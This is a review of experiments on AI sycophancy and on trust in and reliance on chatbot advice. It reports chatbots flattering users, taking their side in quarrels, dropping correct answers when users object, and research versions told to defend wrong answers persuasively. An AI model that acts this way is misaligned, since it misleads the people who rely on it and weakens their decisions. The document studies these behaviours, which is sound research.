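Agreeing with users has raised their trust in an AI in some experiments and lowered it in others. People who ask for advice often reveal what they already think, and a chatbot can then agree with them whether or not they are right. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. It could make an AI seem more useful and more trustworthy, since people like to hear that they are right. But an AI that agrees with everything tells people little that they did not already believe, and those who notice may stop trusting it.

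### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Myra Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. In the first two, each participant read one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided against the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read either a supportive reply or one that said they were in the wrong.

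In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of an agreeing AI compared with a critical one, in points on scales that ran up to 7. The researchers also varied the style of the reply in one of the first two experiments and its supposed source in the other.

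| What participants rated | Written dilemmas (style varied) | Written dilemmas (source varied) | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

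None of these questions measured whether people found the advice useful. Performance trust, the closest measure, averages ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the AI seemed. It rose nearly as much as moral trust, which covers qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, so agreement did not create a gap between usefulness and trust here. People thought better of the agreeing AI, but it left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. When they wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50 percent after a supportive one.

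Whether this is a harm depends on who was right. For the written dilemmas, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the writer owed an apology. For the real conflicts, nobody independently judged who was right, and the researchers had set the AI's verdict before the participant described what happened. Some of these participants were presumably right, and being a little less willing to apologize may have been appropriate.

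People can trust an AI less than a person and still let it influence them as much. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought a person had written it gave it 1.09 points more moral trust, a larger effect than that of agreement. But who they thought had written it did not significantly change how much the reply swayed their view of who was right, or their willingness to repair the conflict.

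Participants also did not seem to notice that the agreeing AI was one-sided. They described it with words such as "objective", "fair" and "honest", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked with the critical version.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

The critical AI told people that they had behaved badly, so the results cannot show whether people rated the agreeing AI higher for its support or the critical one lower for its criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

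In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral AI. They had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take a side, then removed any remaining validating language in a second step. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this neutral AI or a sycophantic one, then rated the support they received.

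The sycophantic AI scored higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), on esteem support, such as recognition of a person's strengths (0.73), and on giving people certainty about what to do next (0.39). On informational support, which covers practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not significant. Given the sample size, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Informational support is close to perceived usefulness, so agreement made people feel more supported without much changing how useful they found the advice. Participants did not rate trust, so we can't tell whether it would have risen like the feeling of being supported or changed little like perceived usefulness.

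The other experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues show how much the wording of a usefulness question can matter. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had regular conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had none. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They may have found the conversations helpful because they felt better afterward, and not only because of the information they got.

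Another 500 people briefly tried all three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that theirs was the most objective. People can therefore prefer one AI over another for reasons other than usefulness or trust.

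Sycophantic AI may also seem less harmful when it is compared with a neutral AI instead of a critical one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result raises the possibility that part of the effect they reported in *Science* came from the critical AI making people more apologetic, and not only from the sycophantic AI making them less so.

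### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Developers can tell an AI to put accuracy ahead of agreement instead of telling it to criticize the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two others were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly. The default version had no special instructions.

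Naveed and Fain first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and supported a wrong one. In another, the model answered general knowledge questions with no pressure from a user. The table also shows two results from experiments with people.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy without pressure | Discussions that lowered people's confidence in their opinion | Average improvement in emails, out of 5 |
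|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 53.0% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 53.6% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 53.6% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The two accuracy tests used different questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but the agreeable ones abandoned correct answers when the user objected.

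In the first experiment with people, 200 participants discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day workweek standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than each of the others on how respectfully it treated their viewpoint (by 0.71 to 0.81 points out of 5) and on their satisfaction with the conversation (by 0.47 to 0.64 points). They also rated how much they trusted the AI's information and reasoning. The accuracy-first version scored 0.52 points lower than the default on trust, but Naveed and Fain do not establish that it scored lower than either agreeable version. Neither agreeable version differed significantly from the default on any of the three ratings.

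This last result is less surprising than it looks, because most of the people who rated an "ordinary" assistant were rating one that already tended to agree with them. On three sets of questions where the user stated a view and the model chose between two answers, the default model sided with the user 72 to 80 percent of the time. An impartial model would do so about half the time.

The accuracy scores came from a separate test. Participants discussed policy proposals that had no correct answer, so they never saw the default or the agreeable versions abandon a fact, and their ratings could reflect only how the discussion went. The results therefore don't show that participants preferred falsehoods. Naveed and Fain's "accuracy-approval gap" compares how an assistant behaves in one setting with how much people like it in another.

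The experiment also cannot separate agreement from tone, as Naveed and Fain point out. The accuracy-first version was told to give direct corrections, be brief and avoid unnecessary praise, while the agreeable versions were told to be warm. The accuracy-first version was also told to admit uncertainty with phrases like "I am not certain, but", while the agreeable versions were told to avoid expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues found that such first-person hedges made people less willing to depend on an AI, so hedging, rather than disagreement, could explain part of the low trust.

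In the second experiment, another 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader scored the drafts without being told which version had given the feedback. People who used the accuracy-first version added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 6.7 for those who used the mildly agreeable one, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

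This null result is not very strong evidence that the versions helped equally. The average improvement was only 0.3 points, perhaps because most participants described their English as advanced and had little to improve. The estimates cannot rule out a difference of 0.15 points, half the average improvement, between the accuracy-first version and the default. Short emails also rarely lead to the mistake that the strongly agreeable version made most often, because the writer seldom insists on a false claim.

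### When agreement looks like flattery

Sun and Wang varied agreement and tone separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026). In their study, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every version first laid out benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's opinion. The chatbot then either argued only for the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. Depending on the version, it also either paid compliments, such as "That's an excellent point!", or avoided praise and emotion.

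Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity by how strongly they disagreed that its answers felt artificial, that it seemed insincere, and that it was pretending in order to please. The averages, out of 7, were as follows.

| | Took the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with compliments and more authentic when it did not. Participants' comments suggest why. One person who got both agreement and compliments likened the chatbot to "a 'yes man'" and said people tend not to take someone like that seriously. Another, who got agreement in a neutral tone, noticed that the chatbot agreed but credited their own arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Praise seems to have given the first person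 a reason to suspect the chatbot's motives that the second person did not have.

Sun and Wang conclude that flattering agreement also lowers trust. Their evidence is indirect, because they estimate how much of the effect on trust passed through authenticity rather than reporting average trust in each version. For "cognitive trust", which covers how reliable, informed and expert the chatbot seemed, the effect through authenticity differed by 0.16 points between the complimentary and neutral versions. Agreement also raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points by making people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Compliments raised it by 0.16 points by making the chatbot seem more like a person.

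These estimates come from separate models, so their sum would not be reliable. But the gain from reduced irritation is at least as large as the loss from reduced authenticity, even if the whole 0.16 counts as a loss for the complimentary version. Agreement combined with compliments clearly made the chatbot seem less sincere, but it is not clear whether people trusted it less overall. Participants also saw little difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

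A result in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment points the same way, although it concerns friendliness rather than praise. Half of the replies had the casual, personal tone of a close friend, and the rest were more machine-like. Agreement raised moral trust by 0.57 points less when the replies were friendly. If the 0.61 in the table above refers to the machine-like replies, as the usual coding would imply, agreement raised moral trust by only about 0.04 points when the AI sounded like a friend. The 0.57 estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 1.14, but it fits the idea that people are more inclined to believe agreement from something that does not seem to be trying to please them.

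That would make neutral agreement more worrying than flattering agreement. OpenAI could withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 partly because users could see what was wrong with it, but a chatbot that calmly endorses each user's opinion gives them less to notice. Rathje and colleagues found something similar in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). They describe people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*).

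### Questions with a right answer

Driverless cars and family quarrels leave room for opinion. When a question has a definite answer, an AI that always agrees is of no use to someone who wants to check theirs. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and consults an AI that is independently right 80 percent of the time. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

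(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

If the AI agrees with whatever the person says, the chance that the person is right stays at 60 percent. Someone who mistakes this AI for an independent one will be 86 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) tested whether people notice when an AI is just flattering and agreeing with them. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer to each question and then a final one. In between, they had to check with an AI on the first question and could choose whether to on the other two. Half had standard ChatGPT, and the other half had a custom version told to praise the user, agree with everything and never correct a mistake.

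With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the AI and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. This measures reliance, although Carro calls it demonstrated trust. The 29 may include people who just kept a first answer that the AI had endorsed.

Reported trust fell after people used the sycophantic version and rose after they used standard ChatGPT, by less than a point out of 5 on every trust question. Carro showed half of the people in each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly for those who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who did not (p = 0.26). This suggests that people lost trust because they caught the AI in errors, although comparing the two p-values does not test whether the change in trust differed between those who saw the answers and those who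 did not.

The written comments complicate this explanation. Among people who never saw the correct answers, 16 used the sycophantic AI and followed it all three times. Fifteen of them said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. They had worked out that the AI was untrustworthy without catching it in a mistake, but they had little reason not to rely on it because the rules did not let them consult anything else.

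Carro's sycophantic AI was extreme, so the results may not apply to a subtler one. Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the custom version had given them accurate answers despite its instructions. The remaining participants had therefore used an AI that reliably agreed with them. Many noticed that something was wrong with it, and 38 percent said they would use a language model again under different conditions, such as in its standard version. They seem to have lost trust in that particular tool more than in chatbots generally.

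### Why the results differ

The experiments compared agreement with very different alternatives. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) tested how much the choice of alternative matters. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies at five levels of agreement: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving and gushing. They rated each reply for trust, competence, warmth and sycophancy.

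Ratings of sycophancy rose as replies went from critical to strongly approving, with the largest jump between mild support and strong approval. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and lower for critical or strongly approving ones. Ratings of competence, which covered how competent, credible and knowledgeable the AI seemed, followed the same pattern as trust.

With a curve like this, agreement can raise or lower trust depending on which two points an experiment compares, so two studies with opposite results could both be right about the same people. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more when it gave the level of approval typical of leading chatbots than when it was critical. Carro found that people trusted standard ChatGPT more than an AI that praised everything.

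| Study | What agreement was compared with | How obvious the agreement was | Whether people could detect errors | Trust in the agreeing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Criticism | Similar to ordinary chatbots | No | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | An accuracy-first version and an already agreeable default | Mild or strong | No | Not significantly different from the default, which beat the accuracy-first version |
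| Sun and Wang | A balanced discussion | With or without compliments | No | Lower through authenticity with compliments, higher without |
| Carro | Standard ChatGPT | Extreme | Half saw the correct answers | Lower |
| Yu and Rau | Five levels, from criticism to gushing praise | Varied | No | Highest in the middle |

The inverted U predicts that Naveed and Fain's strongly agreeable version should have earned less trust than the default, but they found no significant difference. With only about 50 people in each group, they could have missed a small drop. Their participants also talked with one version throughout, while Yu and Rau had each person rate a series of replies. Seeing restrained and gushing replies side by side may make flattery easier to recognize than it is in ordinary use, where people have nothing to compare it with.

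Obvious flattery could also explain the curve. Yu and Rau's stronger replies both agreed more and praised more, so the praise may have lowered trust, as Sun and Wang's authenticity ratings would suggest. If so, an AI that agreed completely in a dry tone might keep people's trust where an equally agreeable but gushing one would lose it. Sun and Wang used only two levels of agreement, but their design could test this at several.

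Trust probably also depends on what people want from the exchange. Yu and Rau found that excessive approval reduced trust in the AI more in conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks than in some personal conflicts. In personal conflicts about relationships, the most gushing replies even seemed warmer than the strongly approving ones. Someone who wants comfort after a row with a friend may accept one-sided support as kindness, but someone deciding whether to challenge a manager needs to know if they have a case.

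The hardest explanation to assess is whether people can detect errors, because only Carro varied it, in a small sample and with an AI whose flattery was obvious anyway. Giving people a task with a right answer is clearly not enough to make them notice errors. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices tried to fix faulty machine learning code with an AI's help. They could find out that the AI was wrong by checking whether the code worked. Even so, those with a highly sycophantic assistant relied on it too much and performed poorly, and most participants did not notice the sycophancy. A beginner whose program still fails may blame their own understanding or the difficulty of the problem before suspecting the assistant that has been agreeing with them.

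## Do ratings predict whether people follow the advice?

People's opinion of an adviser affects what they do with its advice, but ratings are only a rough guide to behavior. Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice when they have reason to expect it to be good. Yet some of Carro's participants followed a sycophantic AI on every question and then called it unreliable. Experiments from 2026 found that people rated one adviser far above another without acting differently, and that people followed an assistant they said they would be unlikely to rely on.

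### Better ratings but similar donations

Maximilian Maier and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). The 572 participants included those who served as advisers. Each decision-maker had a real chance of winning £97 and chose in advance how much of it would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. Those who had an adviser knew whether it was an AI or a person.

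| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice | AI compared with human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the adviser, out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – | +0.92 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | – | +0.89 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – | +0.91 |
| How much the advice changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | – | +0.27 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 | Not significant |

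The difference in trust is large. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the average AI adviser would score higher than about 82 percent of the human ones. The trust score averaged ratings of whether the adviser was honest, competent and loyal and consistently gave their best answer, so it covers ability as well as character.

Donations did not differ significantly between any two groups, but the estimates are not very precise. The published averages and test results imply that people with an AI adviser could plausibly have given from about £8 less to £3 more than people with a human adviser.

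Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the AI and human advisers recommended nearly the same amounts. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans suggested £35.90. The researchers also put the donation question directly to the AI 20 times, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. In conversation, however, it seems to have adapted to what people were willing to give. The human advisers came from the same pool of participants as the people they advised, so they probably already had similar ideas about a reasonable donation.

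This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it is based on the 142 of 294 conversations in which the adviser named a sum. The AI named one in 64 percent of its conversations, and the human advisers in 33 percent of theirs. If people had simply moved toward whatever sum they heard, the AI should have had more influence than the human advisers, because it named one about twice as often.

People with an adviser may also have largely settled on a donation before the conversation. The provisional amount they stated beforehand accounted for roughly 69 percent of the variation in their final donations that the kind of adviser did not explain. The AI also seldom gave them a reason to change their plans, since it endorsed those plans, openly or by implication, in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. An adviser that approves of someone's plan can earn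 a high rating without affecting the decision. Consistent with this, people who trusted the AI more were only slightly more likely to say it had changed their mind (a correlation of .17, against .42 for human advisers).

However, average donations can be similar even if people follow the advice. Suppose one person plans to give £10 and another £60, but both give £35 because an adviser recommends it. Both have followed the advice completely, yet the average donation is £35 before and after. Calculating the weight of advice for each person would detect these changes.

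The ratings also need some caution because the AI and human advisers differed in many ways besides being an AI or a person. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often. The human advisers were not experts, and only 64 percent of the people they advised believed their adviser was human, though the differences in trust and quality remained when only those people were counted. People may have been rating the advisers' effort as much as their trustworthiness.

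### Following an assistant that is always wrong

The donation experiment cannot show whether people were right to trust the AI, because a donation has no correct amount. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with right answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. The adviser was usually an AI that the researchers had told which answer to defend and allowed to make things up.

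On the first four questions, the AI defended the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The main measure was whether the participant then switched to the AI's answer, which is reliance, although the paper's title calls it trust.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). Among students who had conversations with the AI but never learned the right answers, 48 percent switched answers if the AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions, and 38 percent switched if it had always been right. The difference was not significant, so neither a bad record nor a perfect one detectably made the AI more persuasive.

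When students learned the right answer after each conversation, 21 percent switched answers for the AI that had always been wrong and 67 percent for the one that had always been right. Feedback made reliance depend on the AI's record, but it did not always lead to better answers. Among students with the helpful AI, 67 percent gave up a correct answer with feedback, compared with 38 percent without it. They had good reason to rely on an AI that had been right all four times, but this made them easier to mislead the fifth time.

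Students without feedback did notice some errors. On the first four questions, when the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But those who rejected its false claims were no more cautious on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

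### What people said about the assistant afterward

After the last question, participants answered a survey about the adviser. None of the survey questions used the word "trust". In the closest one, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations if they needed advice in a real situation, which measures intended reliance. The table compares these ratings with how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question. It covers the three experiments for which Jones and colleagues report average ratings.

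| Adviser and its earlier record | Feedback | Would follow it in a real situation, out of 7 | Switched to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | |
| AI, always right | Yes | 4.1 | 95% |
| AI, right half of the time | Yes | 3.9 | 80% |
| AI, always wrong | Yes | 2.5 | 61% |
| *Experiment 2* | | | |
| AI, always right | No | 4.5 | 90% |
| AI, right half of the time | No | 3.9 | 88% |
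| AI, always wrong | No | 3.9 | 89% |
| *Experiment 4* | | | |
| AI, always right | Yes | 5.4 | 90% |
| AI, right half of the time | Yes | 4.0 | 55% |
| Human, always right | Yes | 4.3 | 51% |
| Human, right half of the time | Yes | 3.8 | 45% |

In the first experiment, AI advisers with higher ratings persuaded more people. In the fourth, this was also true of the AI advisers and, to a small extent, of the human ones. Across experiments, however, AI advisers rated about 4 persuaded anywhere from 55 to 95 percent of people. In the first experiment, most people switched to the answer of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, although they rated it only 2.5 out of 7.

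Much of this probably depends on how sure people were of their own answers. In the first two experiments, their average confidence in their answer to the last question was about 22 percent. In the fourth, it was 90 percent. People who have no idea of the answer may prefer a suggestion from an adviser they doubt to a guess, and still not want that adviser's help with a real decision. In that case, a low rating and high reliance do not contradict each other.

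The timing of the survey also matters, because people with feedback gave their ratings after learning whether the adviser was right about the last question. Someone who switched and then learned that the advice was wrong could have lowered their rating as a result, so the ratings may not match what people thought when they decided.

In the second experiment, people's survey answers seem to have reflected the AI's quality better than their behavior did. Without feedback, people followed the AI that was always right about as often as the one that was always wrong, but they said it had made fewer errors (3.0 versus 4.0 on a scale from 1, "rarely", to 7, "very often"). An AI developer who measured only reliance would have found no difference between the two.

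In the third experiment, conversation also increased both students' reliance on the AI and their doubts about its accuracy. Half of the students saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer, and the others could discuss the answer with the AI for up to five minutes. On the last question, conversation persuaded 42 percent of students, and the one-line message persuaded 17 percent. Students who had talked with the AI found it more persuasive and likeable, but they also thought it was more likely to have made errors or had incorrect information. This belief is only part of trust, and a long conversation contains more statements that could be wrong than a single line does.

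Likeability may have contributed to persuasion. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that the person would switch were about 2.5 times as high if its first message complimented their intelligence or reasoning. Jones and colleagues controlled for how the person opened the conversation, but they did not assign compliments at random, so the compliments may not have caused the difference.

The fourth experiment's results for AI and human advisers differ from those of the donation study. In the first conversations where the adviser disagreed, the AI persuaded 83 percent of people and human advisers persuaded 50 percent. People also said they would be more likely to follow the AI in real life, so ratings and behavior agreed. This fits Maier and colleagues' explanation of their own result, because Jones and colleagues assigned every adviser an answer to defend, which kept the AI from adjusting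 its recommendation to suit the person. The kind of question could also explain the difference, since a fluent argument may change someone's mind about physics more easily than about how much money they want to keep.

### A change of opinion without a change of decision

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) varied an AI's manner but kept its arguments the same. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that a city was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and how confident they were in the experts. They then talked with the AI, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

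Some versions of the AI were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Some explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The plain version, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made the AI about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version.

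The AI's manner had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Trust in the AI did not change significantly with its manner either. Warmth and personal analogies seem to have affected what people thought of the experts, but not their trust in the AI or their decisions. However, a yes-or-no decision could easily fail to show a small effect on opinion. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 70 to 63 may still approve the budget.

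Yazan and colleagues also asked participants to rate their familiarity with seven AI-related items. Those who claimed more familiarity trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to end up siding with it against the experts. Both associations were small (standardized coefficients of −.14 and .18). Among people with the same familiarity, those who trusted the assistant's competence more were also more likely to side with it against the experts (.21).

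One explanation is that people who know more about AI, or think they do, are confident that they can judge its arguments. They might accept an argument on its merits without thinking highly of the AI that made it. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that these people could overrate their judgment. They note that another study tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate their own, and found that those who knew less were more receptive to AI. Self-rated AI literacy may therefore partly measure confidence.

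This result also may not hold for AI enthusiasts in general. Frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more, but the analysis controlled for how often people used chatbots, so the result compares people who use them about equally often. Everyone in the experiment talked with the AI, so some of those who rejected the budget might have done so after simply reconsidering it alone. The decision had no correct answer or real consequences, so the experiment cannot show whether relying on the AI was a mistake.

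### Designs that made people think for themselves

If people follow bad advice because they do not examine it, a designer could make them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 people pictures of meals and asking them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the pictures.

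In two simple designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these designs also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three other designs used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgments to encourage careful thought. People had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. The table gives results for finding the right ingredient and ratings out of 5.

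| | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
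| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not make people more accurate overall. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, people who had no AI still did much better than people with cognitive forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72 percent of the time with the simple designs and about 67 percent with cognitive forcing. People resisted more of the bad advice, but they also resisted more of the good advice, which mostly cancelled the gain. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the reduction in overreliance was small and not significant.

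Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The direct comparisons only partly support this. People found cognitive forcing more complex, but the differences in trust, desire to use the system and perceived difficulty were not significant. The stronger evidence comes from correlations among participants. Those who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong. Those who trusted it more also followed its wrong ingredient choices more often, but not its right ones. Perhaps people often agreed with the right choices anyway, so trust had less influence on whether they followed them.

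Designers who chose among these systems by asking people which was simplest would pick one that left people more exposed to the AI's errors. Asking about trust might lead to the same choice, but that is less certain. On the full task, cognitive forcing significantly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking get more answers right when the AI was wrong, but it had no significant effect for people who enjoy it less.

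Personal advice usually has no correct answer to check it against, so researchers need another measure of whether following it helped, such as well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI...* (2025), which Maier and colleagues cite, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed such advice but that their well-being did not improve as a result. A high rate of following advice is therefore not enough to show that the advice was useful. But the advice was not necessarily bad, since people may follow sensible advice that they would have acted on anyway, or advice about a problem too small to affect their general well-being.

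### Do people use AI more than they trust it?

Outside experiments, people also decide whether to consult an AI at all, and they may consult one without trusting it much. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Almost 93 percent had used a chatbot. On elections, public services, climate change, health and legal matters, 63 to 71 percent trusted the accuracy of its information at least "somewhat", but only 16 to 24 percent trusted it "very much". For advice on personal relationships, 38 percent trusted it at least somewhat.

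Whether these figures show that people use AI more than they trust it depends on what counts as use. People can try a chatbot once or twice without trusting it. About 68 percent of the sample used one at least weekly, which is close to the share who trusted its information at least somewhat. For personal matters, people may even trust chatbots more than they use them. Of the weekly users, 31 percent turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. That is about 21 percent of the whole sample, well below the 38 percent who had some trust in chatbots' advice on relationships, although the two questions did not cover exactly the same thing.

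In this survey, the odds of trusting a chatbot's information were also 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among weekly users as among everyone else, depending on the topic. This does not show whether people used chatbots because they trusted them or came to trust them through use.

The survey does give a good reason for use to exceed trust in some cases. On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. But an expert may be expensive or unavailable at midnight. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source that they trust enough and can reach easily over one that they trust more. Someone could therefore consult a chatbot every day and still rank it below a doctor. (The participants came from an online panel and probably used chatbots more than the general public does. Another UK survey in 2026 found that 58 percent had ever used one.)

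### Judging advice without having to act on it

Most of the people in these experiments made a decision and then rated the adviser, but others only judge advice, as when they read someone else's conversation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separates the two situations. People generally preferred human advice to AI advice when they had to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but there was no significant difference when they only evaluated the content as bystanders. The preference was also weaker when a decision seemed remote or had little personal relevance.

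In the association's example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan as highly as a human's when they do not have to act on it. This makes sense if a bystander thinks mainly about whether a plan looks good, while someone who has to follow it also worries about what happens if it is wrong. That risk, which a bystander hardly faces, is central to Lee and See's definition of trust.

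The difference could also come from the questions, because bystanders evaluated content while decision-makers accepted or rejected recommendations. An experiment could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the stakes by giving everyone the same advice and questions, and randomly choosing who has to act on the advice.

Other evidence does not fit this contrast between bystanders and decision-makers neatly. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 Americans judge advice to a fictional patient. Although they were bystanders, they found the advice more credible when it was attributed to a human nurse than to ChatGPT or a specialized "AI nurse". The people who discussed their donations with an AI were decision-makers, yet they rated it far above human advisers. However, the human advisers in that study were ordinary participants who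 wrote very little, which may have affected the ratings more than whether the raters had to act.

Large reviews disagree as well. *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?* (Jiang, 2025) combined 170 studies of marketing and customer service, with a total of 63,376 participants. AI reliably improved behavioral outcomes, but its effects on attitudes were less dependable. This is nearly the opposite of finding that people hold back from AI mainly when they must act. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 effects, found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations) and attributed much of it to how researchers study the subject. For example, robots put people off more than AI assistants did. These averages are a poor guide to whether a particular group will prefer a human or an AI.

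The distinction between judging advice and acting on it still matters for AI training. People paid to compare an AI's replies are usually bystanders who judge answers to other people's questions and do not have to live with the results. The meta-analysis compared AI with humans, so it cannot show which of two AI replies these raters would choose. But it gives a reason to check whether they value the same things as someone who has to act on the advice, and perhaps to collect ratings from users after they have seen how the advice turned out.

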